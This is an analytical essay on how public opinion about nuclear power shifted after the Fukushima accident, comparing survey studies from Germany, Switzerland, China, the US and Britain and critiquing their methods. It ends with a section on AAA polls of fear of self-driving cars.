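On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off Japan's north-east coast and cut the electricity supply to the Fukushima Daiichi plant. The three running reactors shut down automatically, and diesel generators took over the cooling. Tsunami waves of up to 15 metres then came over the 5.7-metre sea walls and wrecked the generators. All three cores melted and released radioactive material. The International Atomic Energy Agency rates the accident at 7, the top of its scale. Chernobyl is the only other accident with that rating.

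The tsunami caused nearly all the deaths. Goebel, Krekel and colleagues (2014), in *Natural Disaster, Environmental Concerns, Well-Being and Policy Action*, cite a Japanese police count of about 16,000 deaths by September 2011, while the World Health Organization had observed no short-term harm to health from radiation by 2013.

The Fukushima accident, more than 5,000 miles away, hurt nobody in Germany and made German reactors no more dangerous. A safety commission concluded that the same chain of events was virtually impossible in Germany. Yet in a poll on 14 March, 70% of Germans believed that a similar catastrophe could happen at home. If opinion moved in Germany, it moved because of what people took the accident to mean, which is what Slovic had in mind when he called accidents signals.

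The tsunami still makes it hard to isolate the effect of the nuclear accident, because viewers abroad saw drowned towns and exploding reactor buildings in the same news bulletins. The share of Germans who said they often felt sad rose by about four percentage points. Goebel and colleagues suggest that anger at the plant's operator and Japanese officials was part of the reason, but the tsunami's 16,000 deaths seem at least as likely an explanation.

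### What a panel adds

A panel usually has less sampling error than two fresh samples, because it compares each person with their own earlier answer. For an average score, the margin of error on the change is roughly

margin = 1.96 × s × √( 2(1−r)/n )

where s is the standard deviation of the answers, n is the number of people and r is the correlation between a person's first and second answers. With two fresh samples r is zero. The more stable people's answers are, the closer r gets to one and the smaller the margin becomes.

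Siegrist and Visschers (2013), in *Acceptance of nuclear power*, surveyed the same 463 people in German-speaking Switzerland by post in autumn 2010, in March 2011 immediately after the accident, and in October 2011. Their answers were highly correlated between surveys. If the correlation was 0.8, for example, surveying the same 463 people measured the change as precisely as surveying two separate samples of about 2,300 people each would have.

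Acceptance of nuclear power fell, but the average change was moderate, and respondents' acceptance before the accident correlated highly with their acceptance afterward. Together, these two results mean that few people can have switched between supporting and opposing nuclear power. The correlation alone would not show this, since everyone's acceptance could have dropped by the same amount. Respondents also rated several scenarios for the country's electricity, each with a different share of nuclear power, and their ratings depended strongly on their views of nuclear power before the accident.

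Prior trust seems to explain part of this stability. *Risk Perception of Nuclear Energy After Fukushima* (Kristiansen, Bonfadelli and Kovic, 2016) summarises another paper on the accident, in which Visschers and Siegrist found that trust shaped how people saw the risks and benefits of nuclear power, and that these perceptions in turn shaped acceptance. The links looked the same before and after the accident. People who trusted the operators of Swiss plants in 2010 were still more likely to see benefits in the plants in 2011.

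Kristiansen and colleagues also cite the Swiss panel as evidence that the effect weakened over time. This suggests that opinion had partly recovered by October, but Siegrist and Visschers summarise the shift only as "moderate", without the figures needed to estimate a half-life.

### Interviewed just before, interviewed just after

Even with a panel survey, researchers cannot separate an accident's effect from drift between two waves. Goebel and colleagues addressed this problem using the German Socio-Economic Panel, which has interviewed a large sample of households every year since 1984. Interviews are spread over several months, and the accident happened in the middle of the 2011 round. Of the 10,089 people who answered in both 2010 and 2011, about half gave their 2011 interview before 11 March and the other half afterwards.

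Call the first half "early" and the second half "late". The estimate is then

effect = (late 2011 − late 2010) − (early 2011 − early 2010)

The first bracket is the change among people who knew about Fukushima when they answered. The second is the change among people who did not, which reflects whatever else had happened to German opinion over the year. Subtracting it removes most of that drift. Comparing each group with itself a year earlier also accounts for differences between people who answer early and late in the season. The people interviewed after 30 May, for example, had already been a little more worried about the environment in 2010.

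The method works only if the accident did not influence when people were interviewed, for example by leading anxious people to put off their interviews. Interviewers carried out 80 interviews on the day of the earthquake, compared with 81 on the Friday before and 64 on the Friday after. The result stayed the same when Goebel and colleagues excluded everyone who had filled in the questionnaire without an interviewer, almost half of all interviews. They found no effect when they repeated the analysis as if the accident had happened on 11 March 2010 or 11 March 2012. Worries about jobs, health, crime and the economy did not change in 2011 either.

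The panel's main weakness is that interviewers asked about concern for "environmental protection", and a person could become more worried about the environment without changing their view of reactors. Before the accident, 28% were "very concerned", and that share rose by six or seven points afterwards. The share who rated themselves very averse to risk rose by 1.7 points.

### How long the German worry lasted

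Because interviews continued almost daily, the German data show in unusual detail how concern changed. It stayed elevated for about six weeks and then began to fall. On 30 May the government announced that it would permanently close the eight oldest reactors and phase out the rest. Concern then dropped further, to slightly below where it had started. In 2012 it was no higher than before the accident.

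Half of the jump had therefore disappeared six to twelve weeks after the meltdown. The half-life formula does not fit a path with a plateau, a slide and a sudden drop. The end of the path is also less certain than the beginning, because only about 1,100 interviews took place after 1 August.

Goebel and colleagues credit the phase-out with much of the drop in concern, and they have some good evidence. The fall after 30 May was about twice as large among people whose nearest reactor was one of the eight oldest, and Green Party supporters' concern fell by an extra eight points. The same panel was running in 1986, so they also compared Fukushima with Chernobyl. Concern rose by 10 to 12 points after Chernobyl, did not fall suddenly 81 days later, and was still four to ten points up in the following three years. Coverage in the newspaper *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* rose and fell in almost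 the same way after both accidents, so fading news alone should have produced the same decline after Chernobyl.

But Germany received fallout from Chernobyl and suffered no physical harm from Fukushima. Kristiansen and colleagues quote the risk researcher Ortwin Renn's finding that Chernobyl's effect on opinion lasted longer in countries with more fallout. One would therefore expect worry to last longer after Chernobyl than after Fukushima, even if no government had closed a reactor.

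The second comparison, with Switzerland, is weaker still. The share of Swiss people who put environmental protection ahead of economic growth was 1.8 points higher in the winter of 2011–12 than two winters earlier. Goebel and colleagues took this as a sign that worry lasts when the government does nothing comparable. But one reading after the accident cannot show whether a larger jump had already faded. Kristiansen and colleagues also list Switzerland with Germany and Belgium among the countries that decided to phase out nuclear power after Fukushima, so its government did act. The summary of the journal version, *How natural disasters can affect environmental concerns, risk aversion, and even politics* (Goebel, Krekel and colleagues, 2015), mentions a significant rise in environmental concern only for Germans.

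The phase-out probably sped up the decline in worry, judging by whose worry fell most. But worry was already falling weeks before 30 May, so some of the decline would have happened anyway.

### Opinion on nuclear power itself

Repeated polls with fresh samples are a better source for what Germans thought of the reactors. *Avoiding vote loss by changing policy positions* (Meyer and Schoen, 2015) used online surveys of about 1,000 people, who gave their position on a scale from −5 (close every plant at once) to +5 (build more). The average had fallen to −1.02 by mid-2010, months before the accident, and dropped below −2 after it. Some of the later drop may be a continuation of the earlier decline. An opinion poll quoted by Goebel and colleagues shows a change of similar size, from 62% of Germans wanting a complete phase-out in August 2010 to 71% on 14 March 2011.

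Telephone polls seem to show a larger shift. In 2009 and 2010, up to 40% of Germans wanted to keep using nuclear power, and after the accident only about 10% did. But from March 2011 the pollsters added a third answer, closing the plants as fast as possible. That made the existing phase-out plan the middle option, which may have attracted some people who would otherwise have chosen to keep the plants.

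Supporters of the governing Christian Democrats moved most, from a positive view of nuclear power to a negative one. Greens hardly moved, as they were already close to the bottom of the scale. The two sides therefore moved closer together in Germany in 2011, whereas Eiser found that after Chernobyl opponents hardened their views and supporters explained the accident away. The Christian Democrats' own leaders changed their minds in the same week, which presumably contributed to the shift among their supporters.

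### One Chinese city, three surveys

Lianyungang, on the coast of Jiangsu province, has a nuclear power station, Tianwan, about 1,960 km from Fukushima. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2013), in *Effect of the Fukushima nuclear accident on the risk perception of residents*, had surveyed 300 residents in August 2008. They returned between 30 March and 7 April 2011 and surveyed 368 others, chosen in the same way. Each person rated 27 statements from 1 (do not agree at all) to 5 (completely agree), and the researchers combined the ratings into five scores:

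| Average score, 1 to 5 | August 2008 | March–April 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of nuclear power | 3.34 | 2.65 |
| Perceived risk | 2.82 | 4.62 |
| Perceived benefit | 3.27 | 2.50 |
| Trust in government and power companies | 3.15 | 2.81 |
| Interest in and knowledge of nuclear power | 2.52 | 2.85 |

Acceptance fell by 0.69 points, with a margin of error of about 0.16, so the drop is far too large to be due to chance. It is harder to judge how much of the drop Fukushima caused, because the baseline was two and a half years old and China had been building reactors faster than any other country in the meantime.

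On three statements about nuclear power in China generally, the share of supporters fell by 23 to 36 points, while the share of opponents grew by only 6 to 11. Most former supporters moved to "neutral". On the fourth statement, about welcoming a nuclear power station in the respondent's own city, the share of opponents rose by 41 points. People living closest to the plant had been among the most accepting in 2008, but their acceptance fell furthest after the accident. In Germany, by contrast, concern rose no more than average within 50 km of a plant and clearly more than average between 50 and 80 km.

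The Chinese results also differ from the Swiss ones on what drives acceptance. After the accident, trust mattered about as much as before, perceived benefit somewhat less, and perceived risk much more. One extra point of perceived risk was associated with 0.07 points less acceptance in 2008 and 0.34 points less in 2011.

A third survey followed three years after the accident. Huang and colleagues (2018), in *The changing risk Perception towards nuclear power in China after the Fukushima*, found that acceptance, trust, perceived risk and perceived benefit had all recovered to different degrees, and that interest and knowledge had kept rising. Opposition to a plant in people's own city was still higher than before the accident, according to the paper's highlights. The groups whose acceptance had dropped most also recovered most. Sampling error would produce part of this pattern, because a group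 that scored unusually low by chance in 2011 would tend to score higher the next time.

"To different degrees" is too vague to give a half-life for the fall in acceptance. The half-life was eighteen months if a quarter of the fall remained after three years, but more than seven years if three quarters remained.

As acceptance of nuclear power recovered in Lianyungang between 2011 and 2014, people there became substantially less tolerant of incidents and serious incidents, though their tolerance of minor anomalies hardly changed. They had apparently become more willing to live with nuclear power provided that nothing went badly wrong. In 2011 half the respondents could accept a serious incident, level 3 on the international scale, at most once in 150 years, and a minor anomaly at most once in 50. The researchers added these questions only after Fukushima, so there is no baseline from 2008.

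### Switzerland after the first year

Kristiansen and colleagues continued to measure Swiss opinion after the postal panel ended, with telephone surveys in March 2012 (657 people), March 2013 (1,013) and May–June 2014 (1,000). Each survey used a new sample. On a scale from 1 (in favour of nuclear energy) to 4 (against), the average was 2.9 in 2012 and 2013 and 2.8 in 2014. The drop in 2014 was statistically significant but tiny. People also became slightly more positive between 2013 and 2014 about whether the benefits justified the risks. They worried slightly less about an accident at a Swiss plant in 2014 than in 2012, though that difference could be due to chance.

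None of these surveys began before the accident, so they can't show how far opinion shifted or the half-life of that shift. The closest thing to a baseline is a vote in the canton of Berne in February 2011, a month before the earthquake, in which 51.2% backed a new nuclear plant.

Unlike Swiss opinion of nuclear energy, Swiss fear of radioactive contamination was measured before the accident. The polling institute GfS Zürich asks people every year how much they worry about it, on a scale from 1 to 10. The average stayed between 4.9 and 5.3 from 2003 to 2010, then rose from 5.1 in 2010 to 5.7 in 2011. A year later this fear had "eased considerably", according to Swissinfo's *Fear of foreigners replaces Fukushima* (2012), and the institute spoke of a "fizzle effect". Bühlmann (2012), in a Swiss political yearbook, also described a sharp fall. If more than half of the 0.6-point rise had disappeared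 by then, its half-life was under a year. The general view of nuclear energy, however, barely moved between 2012 and 2014, so whether Fukushima's effect looks brief or lasting depends largely on which of the two a pollster tracks.

Press coverage changed in a similar way, with the tone of two leading Swiss newspapers going from mostly neutral to rather negative after the accident. Within a year they were writing about the benefits of nuclear energy as often as before, though they still gave its dangers plenty of space. How much news people followed made little difference to their opinion, except that regular viewers of local television were slightly more hostile to nuclear energy. Kristiansen and colleagues think even people who rarely followed the news could not avoid hearing about the accident because it dominated coverage.

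They also suggest that the effect had "something akin to a half-life". Their evidence is that women were more hostile than men in the 2014 survey, a difference that had not stood out in the earlier two. On this view, the accident had pushed everyone the same way, and the usual gap came back as the effect wore off. A gap in one of three surveys is weak evidence for that, especially since the surveys did not ask all the same questions.

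### The United States over a decade

Soni (2018), in *Out of sight, out of mind*, compiled seven years of American survey data to test whether Fukushima had a lasting effect on support for nuclear energy. The answer depends heavily on which survey series is used.

Gallup (2012) reported that attitudes a year after the accident were almost identical to those just before it, and that the share who thought nuclear plants were safe stayed between 56% and 58% in three polls over four years. This does not rule out a brief shift, since support in Pew's polls was also almost back to its baseline by March 2012.

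The second series ran from 2006 to 2022 and shows a very different pattern. Its researchers wrote in Innovation News Network that before Fukushima more than half of Americans with an opinion supported building new reactors. Support then dropped below 50% and stayed there for nearly a decade, until 2021. This suggests a lasting change, but the drop may have been small, since a fall from 52% to 48% would fit that description as well as a fall from 65%. Over ten years, opinion could also have drifted for reasons unrelated to the accident. The two series asked different questions, one about the safety of nuclear plants and the other about building more.

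*The Impact of Accident Attention, Ideology, and Environmentalism on American Attitudes toward Nuclear Energy* describes a three-wave survey of the same Americans in early 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, and just after Fukushima. The middle wave separates the effect of the spill from that of the meltdown, but the last wave came too early to show any rebound.

### What returning to people costs

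Panels lose members, and the losses matter if the people who leave would have reacted differently. The true shift is

true shift = stayers' shift + d × (leavers' shift − stayers' shift)

where d is the fraction of the sample who left. Between 2010 and 2011 the German panel lost 5% of its members, and concern about the environment did not predict who left. Even if the leavers had shifted by 20 points more than everyone else, the result would be only one point out. With half the sample gone, it would be ten points out. Over longer periods the losses do become serious: only 7,935 people took part in all four German waves from 2009 to 2012, against an average of about 14,400 interviews a year. People who answer three postal questionnaires on nuclear power, as the Swiss did, are also likely to care about the subject more than most and to have firmer views.

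Interviewing people repeatedly can change their answers too. They may remember what they said and try to be consistent, which would make opinion look more stable than it is, or the first questionnaire may prompt them to read up on the subject. Huang and colleagues saw an advantage in using separate samples, because earlier answers could not influence later ones. The German design largely cancels the problem, because the early and late groups had both been through the same earlier interviews.

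These studies most often lack a later wave. The Swiss panel stopped after seven months and the American one within weeks, and the Swiss telephone surveys started a year late. The Chinese team went back after three years but ran no surveys in between. Only the German panel combined a baseline, daily readings for months and another wave the following year. But by 2012 everyone had heard of Fukushima, so there was no unexposed group left for comparison.

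## Fukushima: comparisons between countries

After Fukushima, Swiss acceptance of nuclear power slipped, German worry about the environment jumped and then faded, and support for nuclear power in one Chinese city fell steeply. Researchers asked different questions in each place, so these results are hard to compare. In 2011, however, three polling organisations each asked the same questions in more than twenty countries. Researchers have argued since then about why the accident changed opinion much more in some countries than in others.

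### The polls of 2011

The quickest comparison was WIN-Gallup International's *Global Snap Poll on Tsunami in Japan* (2011), which covered 47 countries between 21 March and 10 April. Pollsters asked people whether they favoured nuclear energy as one way to provide the world's electricity, and what they had thought before the earthquake. The magazine *Together* reported that, worldwide, 57% recalled being in favour before the earthquake and 32% against, compared with 49% in favour and 43% against when polled.

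Ipsos surveyed 18,787 adults in 24 countries online from 6 to 21 May 2011 and found that 62% opposed nuclear power (*Global Citizen Reaction to the Fukushima Nuclear Plant Disaster*, 2011). Opposition ranged from 81% in Mexico and Italy and 79% in Germany down to 51% in Britain, 48% in the United States and 39% in India (Our World in Data, *Public opposition to nuclear energy production*).

Ipsos' press release *Sharp World Wide Drop in Support for Nuclear Energy* (2011) reported that support had dropped to 38%, "down 16 points from 54%". The 54% probably did not come from an earlier poll. Ipsos had asked opponents whether they had long held their view or had decided recently because of events in Japan, and 26% said recently. Since 26% of the 62% who were opposed is 16 points, and 38 plus 16 is 54, Ipsos seems to have counted every new opponent as a former supporter and added them to the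 38%.

GlobeScan (2011) interviewed 23,231 people in 23 countries for the BBC between July and September. In eight countries with nuclear plants, it could compare the answers with those from a 2005 poll. People chose between building more plants, using the existing ones without building more, and closing them all as soon as possible. The table's last column adds together the two answers that reject new plants.

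| Country | Build more (%) | Close all (%) | Against new plants (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 32 → 18 | 23 → 43 | 51 → 82 |
| Russia | 22 → 9 | 20 → 43 | 61 → 80 |
| Germany | 22 → 7 | 26 → 52 | 73 → 90 |
| France | | 16 → 25 | 66 → 83 |
| United States | 40 → 39 | 20 → 14 | 49 → 58 |
| Japan | 21 → 6 | 15 → 27 | 76 → 84 |
| Britain | 33 → 37 | 23 → 15 | 59 in 2011 |

GlobeScan highlighted Britain and the United States as countries where the accident had made little difference. That is fair for support for closing plants, which fell in both. But the share of Americans against new plants rose by nine points, about as much as in Japan, because people who had been undecided or had wanted closure moved to the middle answer.

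The GlobeScan baseline was six years old, so these changes include a lot of drift from before the accident. The same problem affects CBS News polling that Ramana (2011) cites, in which American approval of new reactors fell from 57% in 2008 to 43% just after the accident.

### Remembered opinions

WIN-Gallup asked people to recall their earlier views rather than relying on old baselines. Those views were not recorded at the time, and memory can err in either direction. *Public opinion change after the Fukushima nuclear accident* (Latré, Perko and Thijssen, 2017), a reanalysis from the University of Antwerp, explains both possibilities. Earlier research found that people underestimate how much their views have changed. But WIN-Gallup asked respondents for their current view, then asked two questions about the earthquake and the radiation leak, and only then asked what they used to think. This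 order invites people to report a change of mind, as did the Civil Society Institute's American poll, which asked about one directly.

Two polls that relied on respondents' memories gave very different estimates of the change in opinion. WIN-Gallup's figures show support for nuclear power falling by 14 points in China and 12 in South Korea. About a month later, Ipsos found 58% of Chinese and 61% of South Koreans opposed to it, and more than half of the opponents in each country said they had decided recently because of events in Japan. That implies a change of about 30 points or more. Ipsos' online samples may explain some of the gap, but hardly all of it.

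Real polls are the obvious check. Bauer, Gylstorff and colleagues (2018), in *The Fukushima accident and public perceptions about nuclear power around the globe*, used a collection of published polls that Bauer had built up over 25 years. They reduced each to one score that ignores the undecided:

acceptance = % in favour ÷ (% in favour + % opposed)

On this scale, the worldwide WIN-Gallup figure falls 11 points, from 0.64 to 0.53. In the Antwerp sample, which leaves out several countries and everyone with missing answers, it falls 4.5 points, from 51% to 46.5%. Bauer and colleagues found an average fall of nine or ten points in 23 countries with real polls, and a median fall of 16.5 points in a looser set of 32. They argue that people in the WIN-Gallup poll exaggerated how much they had changed their minds, but their own figures suggest that, if anything, people understated it.

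The comparison is rough because the countries differ and Bauer's collection keeps only the most favourable poll from each year. More seriously, the error in people's memory of their past opinions may differ between countries. If heavy news coverage both changes minds and makes people exaggerate the change, then a study of remembered shifts partly measures how much coverage each country had.

### Three attempts at an explanation

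Kim, Kim and Kim (2013), in *Effect of the Fukushima nuclear disaster on global public acceptance*, used WIN-Gallup answers from 42 countries to try to predict the change in support for nuclear power from national characteristics such as distance from Fukushima, reactors and press freedom. Latré and colleagues reanalysed the same poll with a different statistical model. Bauer and colleagues repeated the analysis with polls taken before and after the accident. The table shows how each characteristic was related to the fall in support.

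| | Kim and colleagues | Latré and colleagues | Bauer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier opinion from | memory | memory | polls, 2008–10 |
| Countries | 42 | 41 | 28 |
| Farther from Japan | larger fall | smaller fall | no clear effect |
| Any working reactors | no clear effect | no effect | smaller fall |
| Larger share of nuclear electricity | smaller fall | no effect | no effect |
| Longer history of reactors | larger fall | not tested | larger fall |
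| Less press freedom | larger fall | no effect | smaller fall |
| Reactors under construction | not tested | larger fall | not tested |

Kim and colleagues had an explanation for the odd result on distance: accurate information thins out on the way, so people far from Japan were more frightened. The Antwerp team found the opposite in the same data. Their model treats each person as giving two answers, and each country as a cluster of people who resemble one another:

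log-odds of support = a + b×F + c×Z + d×(F×Z) + person's leaning + country's leaning

F is 0 for the remembered answer and 1 for the current one, and Z is a national characteristic such as distance. The coefficient c measures how support before the accident varied with Z. The coefficient d measures how the accident's effect varied with Z, which is the point in dispute.

With no national characteristics in the model, b is −0.96, so the odds that a given person supported nuclear power fell by 62%. Support in the whole population fell only from 51% to 46.5%, which cuts the odds by about 17%. The two figures are consistent because most people lean so firmly one way that even a large change in their odds leaves their answer the same, and only those who were nearly undecided switch.

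Latré and colleagues think the results on distance differ because of modelling choices. Kim and colleagues included distance only in combination with other characteristics, which can distort the estimates for those combinations. It is also unclear how they allowed for clustering. They kept Morocco, where support rose by 20 points, but left out Germany, while Latré and colleagues did the opposite.

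The Antwerp result on distance is fragile too, since it disappeared when the team excluded China, Hong Kong, South Korea and Vietnam. The team used reactor construction, under way in nine countries, as a stand-in for how much people were already discussing nuclear power. The result on construction depended on China and Russia, and it also disappeared when the team used all four answers, from strongly in favour to strongly opposed, instead of two. The team concluded that national characteristics help to explain how much a country supports nuclear power, but are little help in predicting how far an accident will change that support.

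Bauer and colleagues found no clear effect of distance. They describe their estimate as pointing the same way as Kim's, but it is positive, which means a smaller fall farther away, as in Antwerp.

The main effect that remained in their version was that of having reactors, which softened the fall by 62 points on a scale from −100 to 100. Experience deepened the fall by 16 points times the natural logarithm of the years since the first reactor started. For a country with 40 years of nuclear power, the two effects nearly cancel, since 62 − 16 × ln 40 is about 3. They are easiest to distinguish in countries that once had reactors but no longer did, such as Italy and Lithuania. Lithuania may account for much of the finding, because its opinion went from 19 points in favour to 80 points against, a fall of 99, while nearly all the other countries changed by between −42 and +18.

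### Memories of Chernobyl

Bauer and colleagues rejected what they called the event-and-effect model and proposed a *challenge and response* account instead. Almost nobody outside Japan had physical contact with the accident. People made sense of it through the stories, images and loyalties left by decades of argument about nuclear power, so a country's response should depend more on its past than on its location. Bauer and colleagues measured that past by how far opinion fell after Chernobyl, how much support recovered between 1996 and 2010 (the "nuclear renaissance"), and the average level of support over those years.

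The fall in a country's support for nuclear power after Chernobyl was the best predictor of the fall after Fukushima. Among 11 countries with polls around both accidents, the correlation between the two falls was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Support fell most in Italy both times. The change in support after Three Mile Island did not predict the change after Fukushima.

A correlation from 11 countries is imprecise. The usual 95% range comes from converting r to a scale on which its error is regular:

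z = ½ ln( (1+r) ÷ (1−r) ) ± 1.96 ÷ √(n−3)

With r = 0.84 and n = 11, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is about 0.48 to 0.96. The link is probably real, but it could be anywhere from moderate to nearly perfect. A simpler explanation would also fit the data, which is that polls swing more in some countries than in others, whatever the cause.

The evidence on the renaissance is much weaker. Across 31 countries, support fell slightly less after Fukushima in those where it had recovered most. Among the 23 best-documented countries, it fell much more in such places, with a correlation of −0.73. Bauer and colleagues attribute this to disappointed hopes, but the group with the largest falls (Bulgaria, Hungary, Lithuania and Romania) had seen no renaissance. In addition, the polls from 2008 to 2010 are both the end point of the renaissance and the baseline for the accident, so a few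 unusually favourable polls in those years would make both the recovery and the fall look larger.

### What so few countries can show

None of the three studies has as much information as its sample size suggests. If people within a country resemble one another, extra interviews there say little more about the differences between countries. For average support, the equivalent number of independent people is

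effective sample = n ÷ ( 1 + (m−1) × ρ )

where n is the number of people, m the number per country and ρ the similarity of people within a country. The Antwerp sample has 23,331 people, about 569 per country, and a ρ of 0.21, which gives an effective sample of roughly 190. Changes in support may cluster less than support itself, but the number of countries still sets the limit.

Multilevel models allow for this and so produce fewer false findings, but they cannot separate the effects of characteristics that occur together. Japan's neighbours were close to the accident, at risk of earthquakes or tsunamis themselves, and in several cases expanding nuclear power. Support for nuclear power before the accident was also high, at 84% in China and 87% in South Korea, so it had more room to fall. Any of these characteristics could explain why opinion moved in these countries, and there are only a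 handful of them to compare.

Polls taken at the time don't rely on memory, but they cover even fewer countries. Bauer and colleagues had nine predictors for 28 countries, or about three countries per predictor. Their table of correlations also marks a value of −0.12 among 11 countries as highly significant. With 11 cases, a correlation has to reach about 0.6 to be significant even at the 5% level, so they must have counted something other than countries.

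### Britain

Britain is the best-documented country in which the expected shift did not appear. In 2008 Nick Pidgeon, Wouter Poortinga and a colleague described British support as "reluctant acceptance", meaning that people disliked nuclear power but would put up with it to limit climate change. They predicted that a major accident anywhere in the world would change this dramatically. *Public Attitudes to Nuclear Power and Climate Change in Britain* (Poortinga, Pidgeon and colleagues, 2014) tested the prediction with two surveys before Fukushima and three after.

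| What Britain should do (%) | 2005 | 2010 | Aug 2011 | Aug 2012 | Mar 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increase the number of plants | 9 | 17 | 23 | 21 | 15 |
| Replace old plants with new ones | 34 | 29 | 31 | 26 | 30 |
| Run the plants until they wear out | 34 | 33 | 21 | 32 | 27 |
| Close them all now | 15 | 13 | 11 | 9 | 13 |
| Don't know or none of these | 7 | 7 | 15 | 12 | 16 |

Opposition to nuclear power, counting those who wanted to end it either immediately or gradually, apparently fell from 46% in early 2010 to 32% five months after the accident. But a rise in "don't know" answers accounted for more than half of that fall, and the survey method had changed. Interviewers visited people at home in 2005, 2010 and 2013, while the 2011 and 2012 surveys were online.

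The home interviews are the fairer comparison. Between 2010 and 2013, the share who wanted to end nuclear power fell from 46% to 40%, the share who wanted to keep or expand it went from 46% to 45%, and "don't know" answers rose by nine points. Poortinga and colleagues suggest that some traditional opponents had begun to waver, but they accept that adding their questions to a general survey in 2013 may also have produced more undecided answers. Among people who gave an opinion, the share for keeping or expanding nuclear power rose from 47% in 2005 to 50% in 2010 and 53% in 2013.

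Opposition in Britain was already falling before the accident. The share of people who saw risks to Britain from nuclear power fell from 73% in 2005 to 61% in 2010, and then to 55% in 2013. GlobeScan, which interviewed British people by telephone in 2011, also found a shift in this direction since 2005. These figures fit a slow drift in favour of nuclear power that Fukushima did not reverse better than they fit a rise in support caused by the accident.

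British support for nuclear power probably dipped briefly, since Carbon Brief's *Poll* reports that Ipsos found later in 2011 that it had returned to its earlier level. The August survey would have missed most of this dip. If support fell ten points in March and the shift had a half-life of two months, less than two points of the drop would have remained by the end of August.

The share willing to accept new plants if they helped to tackle climate change did fall, from 56% in 2010 and 54% in 2011 to 47% in 2012 and 2013. The share who thought the climate was changing also fell, from 91% in 2005 to 72% in 2013, so the climate argument for nuclear power may have become less persuasive even if people were no more afraid of it.

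Poortinga thinks the British stayed calm mainly because they blamed the accident on the earthquake and tsunami, neither of which they expected at home. "But here in the UK there is the view it won't happen here," he said in PoliticsHome's *Where was the 'Fukushima effect'?*. Of five nuclear risks, respondents to the 2013 survey worried least about a natural disaster causing an accident, although half were still concerned about it. Japanese investigators concluded in 2012 that the disaster was man-made and preventable, but Poortinga and Aoyagi (2013), in *Public Perceptions of Climate Change and Energy Futures*, doubted that this conclusion had reached the British public.

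News coverage also differed. Poortinga cites a count in which 32 statements in the German press and 10 on German television agreed that Fukushima showed nuclear energy to be uncontrollable, compared with eight in the British press and none on British television. Some British commentators drew the opposite lesson. The environmental writer George Monbiot announced within days that he now supported nuclear power, because an old and badly designed plant had been hit by a huge earthquake and tsunami and, as far as anyone knew, the radiation had killed nobody. British officials and the industry also worked together on public relations to protect support for nuclear power, according to Latré and colleagues.

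These explanations were all proposed after the surprising result, and the surveys can't be used to rank them. But a later accident could test the explanation about natural disasters. If it is correct, British opinion should move much more after a reactor failure that wasn't caused by a natural disaster.

### Distance, earlier support and national debate

Distance from the accident cannot explain why opinion moved in opposite directions in Germany and Britain. Berlin and London are both roughly 9,000 km from Fukushima, but the share of people wanting to close all plants doubled in Germany and fell by a third in Britain. Mexico is farther away than either, and opinion there shifted more than in any other country GlobeScan tracked. Opinion could therefore shift a lot in distant countries, though being close may still have mattered for Japan's neighbours, who had reason to fear fallout.

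Earlier support limits how far opinion can fall. In Greece, only about 14% of people with an opinion had accepted nuclear power over the previous fifteen years, so support could not have dropped by the 42 points that Bauer and colleagues report for Bulgaria, Hungary, Lithuania and Romania. Comparing falls in percentage points therefore makes countries that already opposed nuclear power look less affected by the accident. But high support does not prevent a rapid fall. Large majorities in China and South Korea shrank quickly, which suggests that many people there had not held their view strongly.

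In Japan, accidents before Fukushima had already reduced support for nuclear power, including one at the Tokaimura uranium plant that killed two workers. The share of people willing to accept new nuclear plants for the sake of the climate fell from 33% in 2007 to 22% in July 2011 and 17% in 2013, so it was still falling while the shift in opinion elsewhere was fading.

Differences in national debate are the most likely reason for the gap between Germany and Britain, though the evidence comes from close comparisons of a few countries, not from the statistical models. Germany had upcoming elections, a strong, decades-old anti-nuclear movement, and a public that believed renewable energy could replace the reactors. Opponents of nuclear power had an explanation of the accident ready, and newspapers were willing to print it. In Britain, debate over the previous few years had focused on climate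 change, and nuclear power had come to be seen as a respectable way to address it.

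## Self-driving cars and drones: tracking polls

Germans and Britons had heard decades of argument about nuclear power before Fukushima. But when a self-driving car first killed a pedestrian, these cars had been on public roads for only a few years, and most people had never seen one. If Slovic was right that accidents alarm people most when a technology is new and poorly understood, crashes involving self-driving cars should change opinion a lot.

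The evidence comes mainly from tracking polls that motoring clubs, consultancies and campaign groups pay for. The American Automobile Association (AAA), which runs the best-known poll, is a motoring club with tens of millions of members that also sells insurance.

### The AAA series

Since 2016, AAA has asked Americans whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle. These are the main results up to January 2025, including the other two answers for three of the surveys.

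| Survey | Afraid (%) | Would trust it (%) | Unsure (%) | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2016 | 75 | | | |
| Early 2017 | 78 | | | |
| December 2017 | 63 | | | |
| **April 2018 (after Tempe)** | 73 | 20 | 7 | 1,014 |
| January 2019 | 71 | | | 1,008 |
| 2022 | 55 | | | |
| January 2023 | 68 | | | 949 |
| **January 2024 (after the Cruise accident)** | 66 | 9 | 25 | 1,010 |
| January 2025 | 61 | 13 | 26 | 888 |

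AAA's April 2018 poll made headlines. The share of people afraid of self-driving cars had fallen to 63% in December 2017, but it was 73% three weeks after two people died in crashes in March. AAA's *American Trust in Autonomous Vehicle Slips* (2018) announced that trust had "quickly eroded". AAA had asked the same question both times, according to Lake County News' *Consumer trust in autonomous vehicles slips* (2018). Chance is an unlikely explanation for the ten-point rise, because each poll had about 1,000 people and the margin of error for the change is about five points after weighting.

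Polling from the year before makes the effect of the crashes hard to judge. *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (Korosec, 2018) notes that fear had dropped from 78% to 63% during 2017, and no accident can account for that 15-point fall. The three readings before the crashes average 72%, one point below the April 2018 figure of 73%. If AAA had skipped its December round, the baseline would have been 78%, and fear would seem to have dropped by five points after two deaths.

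AAA described the trend in two ways in March 2019. In its press release, *Three in Four Americans Remain Afraid of Fully Self-Driving Vehicles* (2019), AAA wrote that attitudes "have not rebounded", because 71% were still afraid, well above the earlier 63%. In a fact sheet the same month, AAA (2019) wrote that feelings had "remained mostly unchanged" since 2016, with some fluctuation that probably depended on whether the news was good or bad. The fact sheet fits the numbers better, because the press release uses the lowest reading in the series as its baseline.

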